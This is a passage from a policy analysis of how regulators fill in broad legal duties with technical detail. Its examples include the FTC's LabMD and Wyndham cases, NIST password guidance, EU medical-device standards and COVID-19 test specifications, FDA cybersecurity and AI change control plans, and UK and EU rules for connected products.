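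LabMD challenged the order, and in 2018 another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, struck it down. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence had been an unfair practice, but held that the order was unenforceable (Justia, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2018). The order required LabMD to replace its whole programme "to meet an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2018).

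The problem would arise if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying the order, because a court can punish a company for contempt only on clear and convincing evidence of a violation. The judges imagined that LabMD had improved its security and that the FTC then found one measure missing. The two sides' experts would disagree about whether the measure was necessary, and the order would not settle the matter. A judge could add the measure to the order, but the same dispute would arise over the next one, until the court was managing the company's security. Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Reins in the Federal Trade Commission* adds that whether a measure was necessary would also depend on when the FTC brought the case, since the industry's idea of reasonable security keeps changing.

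The two rulings are compatible. *Wyndham* concerned whether a court could judge a company's past conduct, and a broad duty is enough to condemn a company with no firewall. In *LabMD*, the FTC wanted to tell a company what to do in future, under threat of punishment, so it had to be specific. A regulator that relies on a principles-based duty can therefore put off writing technical detail, but it will need some as soon as it tries to correct a violation.

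The Eleventh Circuit covers only Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a company may challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so the FTC could not ignore the decision. Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD in Challenge to FTC Data Security Enforcement* predicted that more specific orders could follow, and they did. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, the head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, described the changes in seven orders from the previous year, including one against the credit bureau Equifax. The orders still required a comprehensive programme, but they now named safeguards that addressed the failures in each case, such as encryption, yearly staff training, access controls and a system for installing security updates. They also required outside assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions and a senior manager to certify compliance every year.

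The FTC in effect began to write specifications, but for one company at a time and only after something had gone wrong. This bases the requirements on real failures and lets the FTC change them in the next order. It works less well as a way of making rules for everyone else, because other companies study the orders for hints about what the FTC considers reasonable, even though the FTC negotiated each order's terms with a single firm that wanted to end a case.

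### When detail is worth writing in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is a general account of when lawmakers should provide detail. Kaplow calls a detailed law a "rule" and a broad one a "standard", which is unrelated to a technical standard. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. To avoid confusion, the following paragraphs use "detailed rule" and "broad duty" instead.

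Kaplow compares the cost of writing a law with the cost of using it. A detailed rule costs more to write because the lawmaker has to find out in advance what people should do. A broad duty costs more to use because everyone subject to it has to work out what it means, often with a lawyer's help, and a court has to do the same in each dispute. The choice therefore depends mainly on how often the question comes up. If thousands of people regularly face the same decision, answering it once in a detailed rule is cheaper. If a situation is rare or varies a lot, the lawmaker may spend money on answers that nobody needs.

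He adds that people may behave better under a detailed rule because they can find out what it requires before they act. Under a broad duty, they may guess wrong or not bother to find out. Court decisions reduce this difference over time, since precedents clarify what the duty requires in later cases. Settlements, including most of the FTC's, provide less clarity because no judge has ruled on them.

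Kaplow also treats how complex a law should be as a separate question from whether to settle its content in advance. He questions the common belief that detailed rules are crude and broad duties are finely tuned, because a detailed rule can make many distinctions and a judge can apply a broad duty crudely.

In data security, the argument favours a detailed rule on encrypting laptops, since nearly every hospital has laptops and they all face the same risk of theft. It gives less support to a detailed rule on protecting an old scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates its software, because the best solution depends on the scanner and the network around it. Some later proposals to start AI regulation from principles use similar reasoning, since AI is still changing.

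An invented example shows how time enters the calculation. Suppose a regulator is thinking of writing a specification for N firms. It would save each firm an amount d per year, mainly on consultants and lawyers who would otherwise have to interpret the broad duty. The text stays useful for T years and costs F to draft. Considering only these costs, the regulator should write it if

N × d × T > F.

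If 500 firms each save €20,000 a year, they save €10 million a year in total. If drafting costs €15 million, the text has to remain useful for more than 1.5 years to be worthwhile.

T begins only when the regulator publishes the specification, but the technology keeps changing during drafting. Suppose the security practice in the specification will be current for three years from the start of drafting. If drafting takes one year, the specification can be used for two years and saves €20 million, for a net gain of €5 million. If drafting takes two years, only one year of use remains, for a net loss of €5 million. A European harmonised standard takes 6.1 years on average, so the practice would have to stay current for more than 7.6 years to produce a net gain.

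The formula leaves out several things, above all the harm from unsafe products. If the specification also prevented €10 million of harm a year, the total benefit would double and the specification would need to last only nine months. A specification that is urgent for safety can therefore be worth writing even if it will soon be obsolete. But if a bad specification locked firms into a weak practice that cost their customers €5 million a year, the net benefit would fall to €5 million a year. The specification would then have to last more than three years, which is longer than the practice would stay current.

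Regulators rarely know these numbers. Firms know their own compliance costs better, and those that oppose a specification have a reason to exaggerate them. The formula also assumes that a text simply stops being useful when it goes out of date, but firms may keep following it, as many did with official advice on passwords.

### Password advice that outlived its evidence

For years, many organisations made people mix letters, numbers and symbols in their passwords and change them every few months. Regular changes made sense when computers were slow, because an attacker who stole a file of scrambled passwords might have needed months to work them out, and a monthly change could make the results useless. A change could also lock out an unnoticed intruder.

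The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave such policies official support in 2004, when it issued guidelines on electronic authentication for federal agencies. In an appendix on password strength, Bill Burr rated a password as stronger if the system required capital letters and non-alphabetic characters. The guidelines also took a password's lifetime into account, since a shorter lifetime gives an attacker less time to guess the password.

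Burr had little evidence about how people choose passwords. He told The Wall Street Journal in 2017 that NIST's network administrators had refused his request to examine the passwords on their network, that he had relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s, and that he now regretted much of what he had done.

*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) was the first large test of regular password changes. The researchers obtained scrambled passwords from more than 10,000 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had made users choose a new password every three months. Each account had a series of old passwords, about 51,000 in total. The researchers cracked roughly 60% of them, which gave them at least one earlier password to work from in over 7,700 accounts.

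They then tested how much an old password would help an attacker find a later one. Many users had made only a small change, such as increasing a number by one or replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol. The researchers wrote a program that tried the most likely changes first. For 17% of the accounts, five guesses at a login page would be enough on average. An attacker who also had the file of scrambled passwords could work out 41% of the new passwords within seconds.

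The data came from one university and only from accounts where the researchers had cracked an earlier password, so the figures may exaggerate the problem for people who choose strong ones. The researchers also could not crack most of the new passwords within seconds, so a forced change would still have delayed some attackers. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether regular changes increased or reduced break-ins. But they showed that the policy often failed at its main purpose of shutting out someone who already had the password, and it inconvenienced every user four times a year.

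NIST changed its advice in June 2017, seven years after the study. It said that organisations should not make users mix types of character in their passwords or change them regularly. Organisations should reject common passwords and those known from earlier breaches, and require a change if there was evidence that someone had stolen a password. In its 2025 revision, NIST changed "should not" to "shall not" and set a minimum length of 15 characters for passwords that protect an account on their own.

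Many organisations took much longer to follow. Microsoft's recommended security settings for Windows included regular password changes until 2019. Only in January 2022 did the US government order its agencies to stop requiring them, within a year. The payment-card standard that Wyndham had agreed to follow required a change every 90 days. Its 2022 edition kept the requirement for accounts that rely on a password alone, unless the company continuously checks the risk to the account.

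No law required most of these organisations to keep the old rule, and NIST could replace its guidance without a vote or a lengthy procedure. The advice survived because others had built it into software settings, contracts and auditors' checklists. An IT manager also had a reason to keep it, since after a break-in it would be easier to point to common practice than to defend a decision to drop the rule early. A regulator that wants to keep interim guidance current therefore has to update its own text and find out who has copied it.

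HHS tried to avoid a similar problem in its 2025 proposal, which would require unique passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations" so that the duty would change with expert advice. But the proposal does not name the source. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), a commentary by a trade group for health-record software makers, objects that companies would have to guess what compliance means. An organisation that followed NIST in 2025 would ban regular password changes, while one that followed the payment-card standard might still require them.

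The EHR Association wants HHS to name a specific source, and prefers a health-care cybersecurity programme that HHS runs with industry. Naming a source would remove the guesswork, but the duty could be no more current than the programme. The group acknowledges that the programme last updated its main publications in 2023 and has published nothing new since 2024.

### A framework in a year

NIST produced its best-known security document much faster. In February 2013 President Obama ordered it to develop a voluntary framework for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. NIST asked the public for information, held five workshops around the country, published a draft in October and issued the final Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014. More than 3,000 people and organisations contributed.

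NIST could work so quickly because it left most of the technical detail to others. The first edition groups security work under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under each heading it lists results that an organisation should aim for, with references to existing standards that explain how to achieve them. Companies could agree on these results even if they disagreed about the right method. One entry, for example, calls for organisations to protect stored data, without setting an encryption strength or specifying which data they must encrypt.

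The Framework was also easier to keep current because the technical detail was in other standards. NIST revised it in 2018 and 2024, and could leave most of the entries alone when encryption methods changed. Because the Framework was voluntary, companies had less reason to fight over its wording than over a compulsory rule's, though President Trump required federal agencies to use it in 2017.

The Framework gives managers a common vocabulary and a list of things to check, but a company could adopt it and still have poor security. It would not have settled the argument over M.D. Anderson's encryption or specified which safeguards LabMD should buy. HHS concluded that the Framework and similar documents had been helpful but were not "sufficiently instructive" to bring health-care organisations into compliance. In a 2021 survey that HHS cites, only half of health-care security professionals said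 their organisation encrypted all the data it transmitted, although both the Security Rule and NIST had addressed encryption for years.

Congress gave the Framework some legal weight in health care in 2021. When HHS investigates an organisation, it must now consider whether the organisation had "recognized security practices", which can include following NIST's guidance. An organisation that can prove this may receive a smaller fine, but it still has to comply with the Security Rule. Its practices do not give it the presumption of conformity that comes with following a European harmonised standard.

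## 2017–2026: Guidance and common specifications for medical devices

In April 2017 the European Union replaced its medical-device directives with two laws. Regulation 2017/745 covers products from sticking plasters to pacemakers, and Regulation 2017/746 covers diagnostic tests on samples such as blood. Both require more clinical evidence than the directives did and closer scrutiny by notified bodies. The first was due to apply from May 2020 and the second from May 2022. Few harmonised standards were ready in time, so the EU issued guidance, adopted common specifications and postponed deadlines, sometimes for the same product.

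### The refused request

Manufacturers could not simply carry on with the old standards. BSI's *Developments in the standardization request for harmonized standards*, a commentary published by Britain's national standards body, explains that standards listed under the directives gave no presumption of conformity under the new laws. The Commission had to request them again. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 15.5.2020 on a standardisation request* (2020) came three years after the laws it was meant to support, and CEN and CENELEC rejected it on 16 June, according to Medtech Insight's *What Next For Standards As CEN/CENELEC Reject MDR/IVDR Commission Request?*

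The dispute was about scope and definitions. The Commission wanted each standard to cover only what the regulations required and to define terms as the regulations did. But most European device standards are adopted international ones, written to suit regulators in many countries. CEN and CENELEC feared that the Commission's conditions would make European standards differ from international ones, and that manufacturers would then have to follow two versions. The Commission's concern was also reasonable, because if a standard defines a term more loosely than the law does, a product could gain the presumption of conformity without meeting the legal requirement.

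The Commission adopted a second request for standards on 14 April 2021, which CEN and CENELEC accepted. Mezher (2021), in *MDR/IVDR*, reported that it called for them to revise about 201 standards and draft 27 new ones within three years. Regulation 2017/745, which the EU had already delayed by a year, took effect six weeks after the request was adopted, with no listed standards.

The first five standards appeared on 19 July 2021, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021). Four dealt with sterilisation and one with tests for irritation. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1195* (2021) listed the first four for diagnostic tests. These all dealt with sterilisation, so they did not help a manufacturer show that its test gave correct results.

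By October 2024 the European Commission had listed 26 of the 277 standards it had requested for general devices (9%) and 15 of the 49 for diagnostics, according to its slides *Standardisation state of play* (2024). In the slides, officials called the shortage one of the most significant problems in putting the laws into practice, and blamed both their own long publication procedures and the committees' lack of experts. MedTech Europe's *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026), a notice from the industry's trade association, gives totals of 65 and 23 by July 2026, or about 23% and 47% of the numbers requested as of 2024.

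Later that month the Commission drafted another update, *Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2026), which would add seven standards on subjects from condoms to medical lasers. The laser standard dates from 2020, with an amendment from 2026. A manufacturer that had followed the 2020 text for those six years would still have had to argue that doing so met the law.

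Many manufacturers followed unlisted standards, since the law requires devices to reflect the state of the art. The Commission indicated that the newest edition of a standard was the best guide to the state of the art, even where the Official Journal still listed an older one. BSI warned that not all notified bodies accepted this approach. Manufacturers therefore had to ask their own notified body which edition to use, and two manufacturers with the same product might get different answers.

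### Four changes to the deadlines

The EU delayed Regulation 2017/745 from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. It then extended the transitional periods during which companies can keep selling certain devices that comply with the old directives. It extended them for diagnostic tests in 2022 and 2024, and for other devices in 2023. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the periods end between December 2027 and December 2029 for diagnostic tests, and in December 2027 or December 2028 for other devices. Riskier products generally have the earlier deadlines.

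The missing standards were only part of the reason for the 2023 extension. When the Commission proposed it, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under Regulation 2017/745 and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Almost 23,000 certificates under the old directives were due to expire by May 2024, and the Commission feared that hospitals would run out of essential products. It blamed the stricter requirements, the small number of notified bodies and manufacturers' poor preparation.

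More standards would probably have reduced the backlog without clearing it. They can shorten arguments between manufacturers and assessors, but manufacturers would still have lacked clinical studies, and there would still have been too few assessors. The extensions kept devices available but left products on sale that nobody had checked against the new requirements. The Commission now describes the extensions as a short-term solution that left the underlying problems in place.

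### Three common specifications

The Commission could also write the missing detail itself. Under Article 9 of each regulation, it may adopt common specifications where harmonised standards do not exist or are not sufficient, or where it needs to address a public-health concern. It must first consult the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national regulators that the Commission chairs.

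As with the older blood-test specifications, manufacturers must follow a common specification unless they can justify an equivalent solution. This puts more pressure on them than a harmonised standard does, because any alternative must match the level of safety and performance that the Commission chose. Makers of products without a medical purpose, such as cosmetic fillers, must follow the specification without exception.

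The Commission used the power in three regulations between 2020 and 2022.

| Regulation | What it covers | Adopted | Time since the 2017 laws | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/1207 | Cleaning and reuse of single-use devices by hospitals | August 2020 | 3 years 4 months | May 2021 |
| 2022/1107 | Certain highest-risk diagnostic tests, including those for HIV, hepatitis and COVID-19 | July 2022 | 5 years 3 months | July 2024 |
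| 2022/2346 | Products without a medical purpose, such as dermal fillers and coloured contact lenses | December 2022 | 5 years 8 months | June 2023 |

These intervals include time when nobody was drafting, so they overstate the work involved. But they show that a firm could wait about as long for the Commission as for a standards committee. Three regulations also did little to replace the 326 standards the Commission had requested.

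The delay mattered most for products without a medical purpose. Legislators had brought them under Regulation 2017/745 because a filler injected for cosmetic reasons carries much the same risks as one injected for medical reasons. However, the regulation would apply to these products only once a common specification for them applied. The Commission had until May 2020, later extended to May 2021, to adopt one. It missed the later deadline by a year and a half, and the products stayed outside the device law in the meantime.

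The Commission then had to extend the specification's transitional periods for products already on sale, because in March 2023 the EU had given medical devices more time. Otherwise, makers of cosmetic implants would have had to comply earlier than makers of medical ones. It made the change on 20 June 2023, two days before the specification began to apply.

The specification on reusing single-use devices could not create a common market, because Regulation 2017/745 lets each member state decide whether to allow the practice at all. The Commission found that countries applied the rules differently, that the requirements were complex and that the market for reprocessing remained very limited. It now proposes to make manufacturers justify any claim that a device is for single use.

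### From guidance to specifications for COVID-19 tests

COVID-19 tests first went on sale under the old diagnostics directive, which required outside checks only for a short list of risky tests and for tests that people use at home. The list dated from 1998, before the virus was discovered, and did not include COVID-19 tests. The maker of a test for professional use could therefore declare it compliant without showing anyone the results first.

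In April 2020 the Commission published guidelines on COVID-19 tests. They explained how to assess a test's performance and recommended independent studies before laboratories relied on a product, but they were not binding. In November the Commission recommended that member states use rapid antigen tests with a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 97%. This advice was for governments buying tests, so manufacturers could still sell tests that fell short.

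Meanwhile, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, a German agency that had long checked HIV and hepatitis tests, compared 122 rapid antigen tests on the same 50 samples between September 2020 and April 2021 (Scheiblauer et al.). All the tests carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. To pass, a test had to detect at least 75% of the samples that contained a lot of virus. This threshold was lenient because these samples are the easiest to detect, but 26 tests failed it, a few of them completely. The researchers concluded that tests should have to meet minimum requirements before sale.

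In August 2021, the Coordination Group published guidance recommending that rapid antigen tests have a sensitivity above 80% in people who had developed symptoms within the past week, and a specificity above 98%. The Commission largely kept this approach in its binding specification of July 2022, so the thresholds had barely changed since 2020. If 1,000 people take a test and 20 of them are infected, a test with 80% sensitivity finds 16 of the 20. Raising the specificity from 97% to 98% cuts the false alarms from about 29 to 20, so a positive result is correct 45% of the time instead of 35%. This gain is useful, but the main change was that manufacturers now had to meet the thresholds and a notified body had to check that they did.

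These figures are far below those for tests that screen donated blood for HIV, which must detect all of 500 infected samples. A rapid antigen test gives a result in minutes but is less accurate, and its sensitivity depends heavily on who takes it. A Cochrane review by Dinnes and colleagues (2022) found an average sensitivity of 73% in people with symptoms and 55% in people without. A manufacturer can therefore make a weak test look strong by testing it mainly on patients with a lot of virus. A minimum score does little unless the specification also controls which samples are used, which is why the Commission's text regulates both.

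The evidence of poor tests probably influenced the specification's content and made the specification easier to justify, but it was not the only reason for writing one. Legislators had decided in 2017 to replace the old list with general risk classes, and national regulators had placed COVID-19 tests in the highest class. The Commission was already preparing common specifications for other tests in that class, and it would probably have written one for COVID-19 even without the German results.

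Manufacturers did not have to follow the binding text until July 2024, more than a year after the World Health Organization declared the global emergency over, and transitional periods gave some older products longer still. Guidance was available within months, and Germany made it effective by refusing to reimburse tests that failed the institute's evaluation. This hurt sales of those tests without a change in EU law. A government that buys much of a product can enforce a technical threshold before the regulator makes it compulsory.

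### Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group

For most devices, the detail came from guidance. The Coordination Group has endorsed more than 100 documents on subjects such as clinical evidence, cybersecurity and the classification of software. The documents carry a notice that they are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of EU law.

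Notified bodies had good reasons to follow the documents anyway. The national authorities that appoint and supervise them also sit in the Coordination Group, so an assessor who accepted a manufacturer's alternative method might have to defend that decision to an authority that had helped write the guidance. In August 2022 the group promised to review its guidance to reduce notified bodies' workload, and asked that they get reasonable time to build new documents into their procedures. This suggests that notified bodies did not treat the guidance as optional.

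Some of the guidance also arrived late. The group published its advice on clinical evidence for older devices in April 2020, a month before Regulation 2017/745 was originally due to apply. Its general guidance on clinical evidence for diagnostic tests followed in January 2022, four months before Regulation 2017/746 took effect. A clinical study can take years, so a company that started one before the guidance came out might have collected the wrong data.

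Guidance also drew on the same limited pool of experts as standards. In October 2024, more than three years after Regulation 2017/745 began to apply, Commission officials suggested mapping the group's documents against the work of the standards committees, to avoid duplication and make better use of experts.

Manufacturers complained about the system as a whole. MedTech Europe surveyed 475 companies in 2022 and reported that certification typically took 13 to 18 months. In autumn 2025, the Commission asked for views on reforming the laws. Respondents broadly agreed that the rules were too costly and complex, and some asked for more consistent interpretation. Of the 427 submissions, 199 came from companies, 61 from business associations, five from notified bodies and one from a consumer organisation.

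The respondents chose to take part, so their answers cannot show how common a problem is. Europe has more than 38,000 medical-technology companies, and the 199 submissions equal about 0.5% of that number. A company stuck in a long assessment has more reason to reply than one that got its certificate quickly, and all respondents knew that their answers might influence the law. Such surveys can identify problems worth investigating, particularly if manufacturers and notified bodies independently describe the same one.

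The opinion surveys are even weaker evidence about the effects of guidance. An assessment might take 18 months because new guidance arrived halfway through, because the notified body was short of staff or because the manufacturer sent an incomplete file. Separating these causes would require dated records of individual applications, including the time each spent waiting for the manufacturer. Comparing similar devices assessed just before and just after a new guidance document appeared would be more informative than another opinion survey.

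The Commission has found some of the guidance useful enough to want it in the law. Its 2025 proposal takes a definition of "well-established technology" from the group's April 2020 document and bases its criteria for breakthrough devices on other guidance. This meant regulators tested the wording in practice before legislators had to vote on it. The drawback is that national officials settled much of the substance years before Parliament could debate it.

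### The FDA's path from cybersecurity advice to a legal duty

In the United States, the FDA also began with guidance, and Congress later added a legal duty. In October 2014 the agency published recommendations on what manufacturers should tell it about cybersecurity when they applied to sell a device, organised around the five headings of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. It recommended that manufacturers analyse threats, explain their safeguards and describe how they would supply updates.

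In December 2016, the FDA added guidance on devices already in use. The following August, it approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, after researchers found that someone nearby could send them unauthorised commands. The agency knew of no patients harmed this way, but the case showed that, beyond a review before sale, manufacturers needed a way to repair devices already inside patients.

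Guidance let the FDA change its position easily. In a 2018 draft, the agency proposed sorting devices into two tiers of cybersecurity risk and asked for an inventory of both hardware and software components. In its 2022 draft, it dropped the tiers and limited the inventory to software.

Congress made cybersecurity a statutory duty in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the device law. The section took effect on 29 March 2023 and applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer seeking to sell one must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must also provide an inventory of the device's software components and have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure. If a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks, the manufacturer must issue an update as soon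 as possible, outside the normal schedule.

The FDA gave companies until October 2023 to include this information before it would generally refuse applications solely for lacking it. The agency published new guidance in September 2023 and added a section on the statutory duty in June 2025. Congress had left most of the technical detail to the FDA, so the agency could change its guidance while the legal duty stayed the same.

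"Reasonable assurance" is hardly more precise than the wording that caused trouble in *LabMD*. But the FDA reviews these devices before sale, and a manufacturer that disagrees with a reviewer can supply more evidence or change the product. The manufacturer risks delay, whereas LabMD faced punishment for disobeying an order it could not interpret. A broad duty is easier to apply if the regulator and the company can settle its meaning in advance. But advance review also gives the reviewer a good deal of power, because a company that needs to start selling may accept a "recommendation" it could have challenged.

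The statute does little about equipment that hospitals already own. It generally applies to a device only when the manufacturer submits a new application, so an old scanner can remain in use without an inventory or a plan for updates.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer may want to retrain AI software regularly, but under the ordinary rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new application. A company might keep selling an outdated version to avoid the paperwork. The FDA proposed a solution in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress explicitly authorized the agency to use it in the same December 2022 law. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025.

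The manufacturer files a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests would control those risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the protocol.

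A hypothetical program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its maker expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner and plans to retrain the program on images from it. The protocol might require testing on 500 new images not used in training, with a sensitivity of at least 92% and no decline on the older scanners. If the retrained version passes, the maker can release it; otherwise, the old version stays in place. The maker could not use the plan to add lung cancer detection, because that would change the program's intended use.

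In effect, the manufacturer drafts a specification for its own product and the regulator approves it. That specification can be much more precise than a standard for all medical AI, and the company can update the product without waiting for a committee. But the test can become less reliable with repeated use. If each inadequate update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent inadequate versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A good protocol therefore has to limit repeated attempts or require fresh test data, as well as set a minimum score.

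The European Commission proposed a similar arrangement in December 2025. Notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes that a manufacturer can make freely, changes it must report and changes that need approval. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would agree on a change control plan. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* notes that specialists have long discussed such plans for AI devices. MedTech Europe (2026) strongly supports clearer rules on which changes need prior approval.

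In the United States a public agency approves the plan, but in the European version a notified body would. Most notified bodies are private, profit-making companies that manufacturers pay, and two of them might accept different thresholds for similar products. The Commission wants closer joint supervision of notified bodies, which would help only if the supervisors examined the plans themselves as well as the paperwork around them.

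### The proposed revision in 2026

Change plans are a small part of the revision. The Commission would also abolish the five-year limit on certificates, reduce notified bodies' involvement with lower-risk devices and place some software in lower risk classes. It estimates savings of more than €3 billion a year. Its evaluation found that the 2017 laws had strengthened safety, but that gaps in clinical evidence made it hard to show whether the laws had met their safety goals. The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment, saying that the changes were targeted simplifications without viable alternatives.

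The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, welcomed the Commission's proposal by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions, provided that it fully protected patient safety. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has backed a text that keeps most of the proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote in December. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text, the 2017 laws and their extended deadlines remain in force.

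The revision would also stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which the EU has already postponed, from applying directly to medical devices that use AI. The Commission could instead set AI requirements under the device laws, for example through common specifications, taking the AI Act's requirements into account. But the proposal says only that the Commission "may" act "where needed", so makers of AI devices could again face broad safety requirements with no detailed text to follow.

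## 2018–2026: Security rules for connected products and essential services

Pacemaker manufacturers in the United States have to explain a device's security to the FDA before selling it. Makers of baby monitors and home routers had no specific security duty in Britain until April 2024, or in the EU until August 2025.

Britain began with a short code and later made part of it law. The EU responded differently under each of three laws. It postponed its rules for radio equipment, wrote the requirements for digital services itself, and published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act while committees worked on the standards.

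### Britain's device code

Many early connected devices had the same factory username and password, often "admin" for both. In 2016 malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying a short list of such logins.

Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) developed the *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* (2018) with the National Cyber Security Centre. It published a draft in March 2018 and the final version in October, after discussions with industry, consumer associations and academics. The code was voluntary and contained 13 guidelines for the "internet of things" (IoT), meaning everyday products that connect to a network. Most of the guidelines describe a result, such as secure communication or easy deletion of personal data, and leave the method to the manufacturer.

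ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, turned the code into a European standard, EN 303 645, by June 2020. This took only 20 months, partly because the committee started from a text that officials had already discussed with manufacturers. ETSI also worked outside the Commission's procedure for harmonised standards, so it avoided the checks that precede listing, but the standard therefore gives no presumption of conformity under EU law.

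Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers have had three security duties under it:

1. They may not give every unit the same default password.
2. They must publish a way for people to report security flaws, and state when those people can expect a reply.
3. They must state how long the product will receive security updates.

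These duties correspond to the first three points of the code, which DCMS had prioritised because it expected them to bring the largest security benefit in the short term. The duties are also easy to check. An inspector can compare the passwords of two units and look on a website for the information the other duties require. Another point in the code, a small "attack surface", is harder to check because the inspector must judge how small is enough for what the device does.

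The law requires less than the code recommended, even on these three points. The code called for manufacturers to keep software updated, but the law only requires them to announce when updates will end, which can be soon after the sale. A camera could also comply while sending its video unencrypted. Manufacturers that follow the relevant parts of EN 303 645, a standard based on the government's code, count as complying.

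The voluntary code had a limited effect on flaw reporting. In January 2023, more than four years after the code was published, the IoT Security Foundation (2023), an industry body, reported that 72.9% of the manufacturers it had examined had no disclosure policy (a document that tells security researchers how to report a flaw).

Many firms were also unprepared when the duties began. The compliance-testing company SafeShark checked 124 products and found that 92 (74%) failed, according to Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024). Only 41% of the manufacturers' websites explained how to report a flaw, and only a quarter of the product websites gave the date when updates would end. SafeShark had a commercial interest in finding failures, and it ran the checks within days of the deadline. But manufacturers could have corrected many of these failures by editing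 a web page.

Compliance has improved slowly since then. The share of manufacturers with a disclosure policy reached 35.59% in 2024, according to Rowe's *Consumer IoT product vulnerability disclosure*. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) found in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* that it rose by just under 5% in 2025. They also checked more strictly whether each policy said when the company would acknowledge and resolve a report, and 136 of 491 manufacturers (27.7%) passed, according to IoT Insider. Commsrisk, a trade news site, sees good progress among the best-known brands but warns consumers to be careful with products on Amazon.

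These surveys cover manufacturers worldwide, including some that may not sell in Britain, so they don't measure the British compliance rate. Some firms were also preparing for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Even an excellent disclosure policy doesn't show that a company's products are secure. Before the duties took effect, the British government commissioned a survey of manufacturers, DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT*. Repeating that survey would give better evidence about the law than the global counts.

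DCMS promised in the code to publish updates at least every two years, but the government's page for the code lists none since October 2018. ETSI revised its version in 2024.

### The delay for radio equipment

In 2022 the EU added three security requirements to its existing law on radio equipment, which covers anything with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a mobile connection. BSI's *Radio Equipment Directive cybersecurity testing for radio products* lists them: equipment must not harm networks, must protect personal data and must support features that prevent fraud. The data requirement also covers some products that never connect to the internet, including toys, childcare devices and wearables, according to the UK government's *Regulation (EU) 2022/30 factsheet*.

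The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in August 2022, two years before the requirements were due to apply. Think WIoT's *New Cybersecurity Rules for Radio Equipment* explains that the committees had considerable trouble with the range of products, since the same text had to suit a smart watch and a payment terminal. In 2023 the Commission postponed the requirements by a year, to 1 August 2025, to allow more time for the standards.

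The resulting standard, EN 18031, has three parts, covering networks, personal data and fraud. The Commission listed all three on 30 January 2025, six months after the rules were originally due to apply. Without the postponement, manufacturers would have had to comply for those six months without a listed standard, and many would have needed a notified body.

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) attached four restrictions to the listing. The first, which changes little in practice, applies to all three parts and excludes their examples and explanations from the presumption of conformity. A manufacturer therefore cannot prove compliance by pointing to an example printed beside a requirement.

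The second restriction concerns passwords and also applies to all three parts. The password clauses allowed a product to let its user skip setting or using a password. A manufacturer that offers this option loses the presumption of conformity, because a stranger could open the device's settings or watch its camera. Manufacturers can easily avoid the restriction. *Guia aplicacion EN 18031*, from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, explains that it does not affect a manufacturer that makes every user set a password.

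The third restriction protects children and applies to the part on personal data. That part offers several ways to control who can use a toy or childcare device, but some of them might leave parents with no control. For example, a talking toy might accept a connection from any phone in the room. The presumption holds only if the method the manufacturer chooses ensures that a parent or guardian controls access.

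The fourth restriction, on software updates for equipment that handles money, is the hardest to avoid. The standard's criteria accept an update method based on digital signatures, secure communication, access control or another mechanism. According to a summary by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, none of these is enough on its own to protect financial assets. A digital signature, for instance, proves who issued an update but may not stop a thief from reinstalling an old, genuine version with a known flaw. The Commission therefore withheld the presumption from these criteria altogether. In a checklist for assessors, NIST (2025) states that a product affected by a restriction must go to a notified body.

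The extra year therefore produced a usable but incomplete standard. Lack of time does not explain the password gap well, since DCMS had put default passwords at the top of its list in 2018 and the committees wrote whole clauses on them. The committees may have wanted to allow for products that are awkward to use with a password. The Commission disagreed, but it restricted the standard instead of refusing it, so most manufacturers could use most of the text before the deadline.

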